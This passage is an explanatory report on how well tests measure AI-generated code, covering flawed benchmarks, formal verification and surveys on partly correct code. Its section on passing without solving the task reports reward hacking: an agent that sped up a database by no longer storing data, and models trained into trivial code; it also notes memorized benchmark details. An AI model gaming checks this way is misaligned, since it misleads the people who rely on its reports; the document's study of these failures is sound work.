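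Ordinary tests often leave out requirements such as security. Kadam describes BaxBench, a benchmark in which evaluators attack server programs that have passed their functional tests. The attacks succeeded against about half of each model's passing programs. On SusVibes, which uses tasks from real projects, leading agents wrote working but insecure code about 40% of the time.

### Tests that reject correct code

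A test can also fail a program that does what the request asked. This happens when the test checks a detail that the request left open, or when the request was ambiguous, as with the "area" under a curve in Diehl and colleagues' study. Chong and colleagues found that the human version of a new jansson function returned −1 for anything that isn't an object, although the function's description said to return 0. A test based on that version would reject a program that followed the description.

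Incorrect code can pass SWE-bench's tests because they come from the same pull requests as the human fixes. Each task has tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, plus regression tests, which check that existing features still work. The model sees the bug report but not the tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, of two main kinds:

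- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem asks pylint, a code checker, to use type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a working solution with another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request. One problem comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description covers one of them, and the tests cover all three.

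The audit covered only problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, and the 362 unaudited problems could include more.

This makes the highest scores on SWE-bench Verified harder to believe. A model that scores 97% fails 15 problems, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It may sometimes infer the missing details from nearby code, but it may also have memorized them. One problem in Django, a web framework, needs a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the Django 4.1 release notes.

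OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were found to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, engineers found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

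Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass rather than too hard, because their weak tests accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review in 4.1%. The overall pass rate could therefore be too high or too low, depending on which errors are more common for a particular model.

### Passing without solving the task

Models can also satisfy tests in ways that defeat the purpose of the task. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed its tests but was useless. Kadam's review found the same pattern with other automatic measures of code quality, and some models learned in training to write trivial code. The risk is greatest when a model can see the tests or trains on their results.

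If an agent that writes its own tests misunderstands the task, its code and tests may agree with each other and both be wrong. Hamdi and colleagues analysed 249 runs in which agents submitted incorrect engineering code after checking it themselves. In 73.1% of the runs the tests covered too little, and in 28.5% they shared an error with the code. LLMs classified the runs, using categories that the team had developed by reading some of them.

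Writing good tests is also a different skill from writing good code. Hamdi and colleagues counted a test as successful only if it accepted the reference solution and rejected programs with known faults. The best model at writing code had a success rate of 87.1% on programs but only 49.9% on tests. The best model at writing tests reached 82.6%. When the team gave coding and testing to separate agents, the chance of three correct programs in three attempts rose to 88.8%, from at most 78.8% with a single agent.

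### Proof as a stronger standard

Formal verification proves that a program has a stated property on every input the property covers. Someone first writes the property in a mathematical language. A person or a model then writes a proof, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

For the list function at the start of this section, the full property is that the result is in increasing order, has no duplicates, and contains exactly the numbers that appear in both lists. Nobody can prove this for ChatGPT's version, because [6, 8, 1] is a counterexample. But it should be possible to prove that the function always finishes without crashing when both lists contain only whole numbers, even though it can return those numbers in the wrong order.

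The largest recent project of this kind mainly proves that code doesn't crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs, produced with the company Theorem, of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs, but the libraries were existing software, so the project doesn't measure the correctness of generated code.

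Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Pre-QED*. Many open-source projects already have fuzz harnesses, short programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. The system compiles the library and its harness into one program, adding checks that make it crash on invalid memory access. It then combines the program with a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and generates a statement that the program never crashes.

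Claude writes a proof of that statement in Rocq, a proof-checking system. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the new version. The team penalized and audited these repairs because removing a program's functionality is an easy way to stop it from crashing.

The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with tens of megabytes of input. Each proof covers every input smaller than 64 MB and shows that the program finishes. The guarantee still depends on the generated statement, the model of the machine and the proof checker.

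It also covers only what the harness does. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that opens a block of data, reads from it in pieces and closes it. The reading function limits each request with this line:

```c
if (len > h->cap) len = h->cap;
```

Here `cap` is the total size of the data, but the limit should be the amount that remains. The harness reads only once, from the beginning, where the two amounts are equal, so it never crashes and the proof succeeds. If another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. Even the claim that the library has no memory errors is too broad, because the proof covers only one way of using it.

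Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls, and have released them for 29 libraries. They present the harnesses as open challenges because proofs about arbitrarily long sequences are harder.

Proving that code does what someone wanted requires a description of its purpose. Some harnesses contain part of one, such as a check that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. lean-zip, a compression program that Lorica describes, has a proof of this property for all data and every compression setting. But a program that returns its input unchanged both times also has the property, so a complete specification would have to include more than this.

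A published standard can supply much of the missing specification. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic's project proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format matches the format's written specification. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 theorems about parts of another compression library. They establish that the code is memory-safe and that, if it finishes, its results match a mathematical model. Agents wrote the proofs, but people kept control of the specifications.

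That division of work matters because a model that misunderstands a task can write a wrong specification and then prove that its code meets it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the main difficulty. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but points out that verified systems can still have bugs.

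### How to read a "fully correct" rate

Two kinds of error affect any "fully correct" rate that comes from tests. Let *p* be the true share of correct programs, *r* the share of correct programs that the tests reject, and *f* the share of incorrect programs that they accept. Then:

pass rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

Suppose a test suite rejects 5% of correct programs and accepts 10% of incorrect ones. A model that is right 20% of the time will score 27%, and one that is right 90% of the time will score 86.5%, so the same tests overstate the weaker model's rate and understate the stronger one's. In practice, *f* also varies between models, as it does between GPT-4 and CodeGen, so no single correction works for every score.

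Copilot's 2022 pass rate of 28.7% on HumanEval probably overstates how many of its programs were correct. Mistral 7B, a small open model, had the same pass rate on the original tests but only 23.8% on HumanEval+, which has more tests. Pass rates for other models with similar scores fell by about 13% to 19% in relative terms. A similar fall would put Copilot's rate between 23% and 25%, with about 38 to 41 programs passing instead of 47. Some of those programs could still be incorrect, since a larger set of tests can also miss errors.

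## Is partly correct code useful to a programmer?

A programmer can edit generated code before using it, so a program that fails some tests may still save work. Yetiştiren and colleagues had expected assistants either to understand a request or to miss it, but found many partly correct programs. They argue that these should count as partial successes, because people's first drafts are usually wrong too and improve with revision. They take even one passed test as a sign that a programmer could get the code to work.

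Nguyen and Nadi make the same assumption when they call every partially correct LeetCode solution a useful starting point. By that standard, Copilot helped with 61% to 91% of the problems, depending on the language.

A stricter definition of a useful start gives much lower rates. The table shows these rates, recalculated from the published test counts. Each column counts the fully correct programs plus those that passed the stated share of tests.

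| Language | Fully correct only | More than 90% of tests | More than half | At least one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 58% | 61% | 79% | 91% |
| Python | 42% | 55% | 67% | 82% |
| C | 39% | 45% | 55% | 67% |
| JavaScript | 27% | 30% | 36% | 61% |

The values in the middle columns may be somewhat too low because LeetCode stops at the first failed test. Even so, ten of the 44 partially correct programs are recorded as passing less than 10% of the tests, and only eight as passing more than 90%. One of the 44 is the Python program made of 43 `if` statements, which is little help to someone who needs a general method.

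### Two repairs of one line

Yetiştiren and colleagues support their case with two programs that a single edit would fix. In the first, ChatGPT had to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given piece of text. It wrote this loop:

```python
for i in range(len(string), 0, -1):
    if is_palindrome(string[i:]):
        return string + string[:i][::-1]
```

The loop should find the longest ending that is already a palindrome, then add the text before it in reverse. But it starts after the last letter, where the remaining text is empty. Empty text counts as a palindrome in the helper function, so the loop stops at once and adds the whole input in reverse. For "cat" it returns "cattac" instead of "catac".

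This program passed 20% of its tests, and changing the loop to start at the first letter raised the score to 100%. But the original was correct only for empty text, which an earlier line handles separately, so the passed test was no evidence that the loop was nearly right.

The second program, by CodeWhisperer, had to check whether two words use the same letters, ignoring repeats. It compared sorted lists of letters, which include repeats, instead of sets, and scored 57%. It answers `False` on all six examples in the prompt, which is right for three of them, so a function containing only `return False` would do equally well on those examples.

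As with HumanEval problem 66, the pass fractions don't show how close these programs were to working. The size of the edit is also a poor measure of the effort needed, because a programmer fixing the palindrome loop first has to find out why it stops immediately.

### Programmers' ratings of failed code

In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked 49 professional programmers from a large technology company what they thought of partly correct code. Most of the programmers had never used an assistant like Copilot. The researchers worked at Microsoft Research, whose parent company owns GitHub.

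The programs came from five models, two versions of CodeGen and three of Codex, and covered 60 HumanEval problems. For each of 12 tasks, a participant saw the problem, its tests, one generated program and the reference solution, then answered three questions on five-point scales:

1. Do the two programs do the same thing? At this stage, participants didn't know which one a model had written.
2. How useful would the generated program be as a starting point?
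3. How much effort would it take to correct it?

The team excluded three people who answered unusually fast and judged correctness worse than chance. The other 46 gave 552 sets of ratings covering 290 programs.

| Result of the tests | Programs | Rated at least "somewhat useful" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all | 77 | 75 (97%) |
| Failed at least one | 213 | 90 (42%) |

So more than half of the programs that participants found useful had failed the tests. One counted even and odd numbers and needed only a call to `abs`, the same fix as version 3 of the digit-sum program.

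Ratings of usefulness correlated more strongly with the expected ease of repairing the code (0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with its perceived accuracy (0.87). Dibia and colleagues conclude that saving effort matters at least as much to programmers as accuracy does.

### A score that gives credit for closeness

Dibia and colleagues then looked for an automatic score that would match the ratings better than test results alone. They measured how close each program's text was to the reference:

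edit similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

Their combined score adds this to the test result, up to a maximum of 1:

combined score = min(1, pass + edit similarity)

"Pass" is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. With version 5 of the digit-sum program as the reference, version 3 scores 0.92 because it lacks five of the reference's 61 characters. Version 1 lacks only a colon and scores 0.98, although it passes no tests. A correct program scores 1 even if it looks nothing like the reference, which avoids the main fault of BLEU. But a faulty program that uses a different method from the reference scores low, however easy it would be to fix.

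The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with usefulness, compared with about 0.61 for test results alone and 0.48 for edit similarity alone. The paper reports the gain over test results alone as a 14% improvement. The combined score still leaves about half of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

Test results also predicted the effort ratings better than edit similarity did (0.62 against 0.48), although edit similarity directly measures how much text has to change. This fits the palindrome example, where the edit is short but working out what is wrong takes some thought.

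### What the ratings leave out

The study's main weakness is that participants saw a correct solution beside the generated one, which a programmer using Copilot would not have. Comparing two programs is much easier than finding a fault in one, so the participants, who did not edit any code, probably underestimated the effort of a real repair.

The choice of problems also favoured code that looked repairable. For the largest Codex model, test results and edit similarity disagreed on about 30% of a random sample of problems. Dibia and colleagues wanted to study these disagreements, so they aimed to make them two-thirds of their study's sample. In a third of the study's problems, this model's program failed its tests but closely resembled the reference.

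Failed programs with low similarity mostly got low ratings, so the share rated useful would probably be below 42% in an ordinary sample of failures. The share could also differ on larger tasks, since HumanEval's functions are short enough to read in full.

The correlation of 0.94 may be partly due to the order of the questions. Participants rated effort immediately after usefulness, and someone who has just called a program useful may be reluctant to say it needs a lot of work.

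### Repairing Copilot's and students' bugs

Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues (2022), in *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer*, measured actual repairs, though software made them. The researchers collected 50 Copilot solutions to each of five assignments from a Python course and compared them with students' submissions. Of the students' submissions, 59% were correct, compared with 35% of Copilot's.

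A tool called Refactory repaired the faulty programs. It finds the correct solution whose structure is closest to the faulty program's, then changes parts of the faulty program until it passes the tests. These are the averages over the five assignments:

| | Copilot | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs repaired | 95% | 89% |
| Time per repair | 4.94 seconds | 6.48 seconds |
| Size of the repair, relative to the program | 0.33 | 0.35 |

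Moradi Dakhel and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that Copilot's bugs are easier to fix than those of junior programmers. Copilot's programs needed smaller repairs than students' programs on three assignments but larger ones on the other two. On one assignment, finding a position in a sorted list, Copilot's programs took almost four times as long to repair.

Copilot also produced duplicate programs. Its 28 correct solutions to one assignment included only two distinct programs, and it repeated faulty programs too, so the averages cover fewer different bugs than the number of solutions suggests. Refactory also needs a correct solution to work from, which the participants in the Microsoft study had as well. A difference of 1.5 seconds in a computer's repair time is weak evidence of how long a person would take.

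One common error seems easy for a person to fix. An assignment asked for a list of people with "older people" at the front, and 92% of Copilot's suggestions put the youngest first. When the researchers changed the wording to "descending order", the share of correct solutions rose from 14% to 79%. A programmer who understands what went wrong can therefore sometimes correct the request instead of the code, but they first have to notice that the order is wrong.

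### Time spent on code that is almost right

Surveys suggest that programmers spend a lot of time checking and repairing AI-generated code. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 66% of respondents complained of AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% complained that debugging AI-generated code takes more time, according to ADTmag (2026). These percentages don't measure how many hours respondents spent on the problem.

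In a survey Stack Overflow (2026) published in October 2026, 48% of those asked about trust said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Only 7% said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. The survey's overall trust figure of 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk work or only when they can check it. It isn't comparable with the 31% reported in 2025 because the answer options were different, though Stack Overflow presents the change as a jump in trust. Our World in Data (2026) also points out that respondents choose to take part and aren't a random sample of developers.

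In surveys by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output, so some of the repair work may fall on someone other than the person who accepted the code.

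Sonar surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* reports that faster code generation hasn't brought the large productivity gains many people expected, and that verification has become a problem instead. Sonar sells tools for checking code, including SonarQube, so it benefits from that conclusion. But Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a similar pattern in other studies, in which developers released more software but worked longer hours and fixed more problems after release.

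People can also misjudge how long their work takes. The blogger Dubach discusses a trial by METR, a research organization, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down although the developers believed the tools had made them faster. Dubach considers this misperception a more robust finding than the size of the slowdown, which was measured with older tools. That misperception is a reason to be cautious about both the reported savings and the effort ratings in the Microsoft study. None of these surveys separates partly correct code from code that fails completely, so they can't show how useful partly correct code is.

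### Suggestion acceptance rates

The makers of code assistants can measure usefulness without surveying programmers, by counting how often they accept suggestions. Ziegler and co-authors (2022) compared Copilot usage data with answers from 2,631 developers about their productivity. According to Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, the acceptance rate was more closely related to those answers than the other measures were, including how much accepted code stayed in the file and how much stayed there unchanged.

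This makes the acceptance rate a reasonable guide to whether developers feel that Copilot helps them. It is much weaker evidence that Copilot saves time, because the developers rated their own productivity. In an experiment with 24 participants, which Moradi Dakhel and colleagues also describe, participants preferred to use Copilot because it gave them good starting points, but it didn't necessarily make them faster or more successful at their tasks.

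Acceptance is also weak evidence of correctness. Programmers often accept a suggestion before running it, sometimes just to read it in place, and may then rewrite or delete it. Code with a hidden fault looks the same as correct code, so it is harder to reject than code with an obvious one. Even in the Microsoft study, where participants could see a correct solution on the screen, their judgements of accuracy had a correlation of only 0.66 with the test results.

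### GitHub's trial with 202 developers

GitHub's post on Copilot and code quality describes a randomized trial that evaluated developers' finished work rather than Copilot's suggestions. GitHub recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and randomly assigned them to work with or without Copilot. Each had to write part of a web server for restaurant reviews, and ten unit tests checked the code. GitHub received valid submissions from 104 developers with Copilot and 98 without.

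Developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely, in relative terms, to pass all ten tests, but the number who passed is unclear. The post refers to "the 25 developers" whose code passed every test, but no split of 25 people between groups of 104 and 98 gives a relative difference of 53.2%.

Developers who had passed all the tests then reviewed the submissions without knowing which ones involved Copilot. Code written with Copilot had 18.2 lines per "code error", compared with 16.0 without it. But GitHub's definition of a code error covers things like unclear names and long lines, and explicitly excludes faults that stop the program from working. The reviewers also rated the Copilot code slightly higher for qualities such as readability. These gains are given as 1% to 3% in the post's text, but as 2.47% to 4.16% in its table.

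GitHub sells Copilot and its own customer research team ran the trial, so independent replication would make the result more convincing. The company later corrected the post, removing an invalid submission and changing a chart, and says the findings remained statistically significant. GitHub doesn't report how many of the 41 missing developers were in each group. If weaker programmers dropped out of one group more often, the comparison would be biased.

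Even taken at face value, the trial doesn't show that partly correct suggestions are useful. The developers with Copilot may have done better because many of its suggestions were fully correct, or because they spent the time they saved on testing. GitHub didn't report how many suggestions needed repair or how long the repairs took. The trial does show that experienced developers using Copilot on one small task could end up with more correct code, despite any faulty suggestions.

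### When a partial answer saves time

Whether a faulty suggestion is worth keeping depends on how long it takes to find and fix the fault. If that takes longer than writing the function from scratch, the programmer should discard the suggestion. For someone who repairs every faulty suggestion, the average time per function is:

time to check + share of suggestions that are wrong × time to find and fix a fault

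Suppose writing a function takes ten minutes, checking a suggestion takes two, and half of the suggestions are wrong. A programmer who can repair a wrong suggestion in four minutes spends an average of four minutes per function, which saves six. One who needs 20 minutes for a repair averages 12 minutes per function and would be faster without the assistant. That programmer could limit the loss by giving up early and writing the function themselves, but it is hard to know in advance how long a bug will take to find.

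Partly correct code should help experts more than beginners, mainly because an expert may see at once that a loop runs in the wrong direction, while a beginner may not know what the loop is for. Developers seem to choose tasks that suit their expertise. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI said they use it to generate code in areas they already know.

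Moradi Dakhel and colleagues likewise conclude that Copilot can help experts but can be a liability for novices, who may accept buggy code as correct. But their study didn't observe either group using Copilot. Beginners can benefit, at least on some tasks. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, students' code passed more tests with Copilot than without it.

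As models improve, checking suggestions takes a larger share of the programmer's time and repairing them a smaller one. If only 5% of suggestions in the example above were wrong, the expert would spend 2.2 minutes per function, two of them on checking. The programmer has to check every suggestion because a correct program and an almost correct one can look alike.

The calculation also assumes that the programmer notices every fault. A failure on a single unusual input is harder to notice than a crash on every call, and may reach users. Code with a high pass fraction can therefore have faults that are easier to miss, even if they would be quick to fix. Good tests reduce this risk by showing which inputs fail, so partly correct code is most useful in projects that already have them.
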